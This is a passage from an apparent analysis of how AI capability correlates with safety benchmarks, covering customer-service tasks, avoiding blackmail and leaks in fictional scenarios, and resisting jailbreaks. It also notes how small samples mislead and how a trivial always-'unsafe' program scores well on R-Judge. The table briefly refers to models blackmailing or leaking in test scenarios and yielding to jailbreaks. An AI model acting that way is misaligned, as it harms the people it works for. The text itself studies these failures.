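| Completing customer-service tasks | 0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

Capability predicted success at the tasks much better than it predicted safety. The 0.34 for jailbreaks is about as weak as the link the UK AI Security Institute found between science scores and robustness. But the differences between the two groups could be due to chance, so these figures aren't evidence that the relationship has changed over time.

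Comparing only a few models can be misleading. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. They also found that a program needs no capability to score well on R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested.
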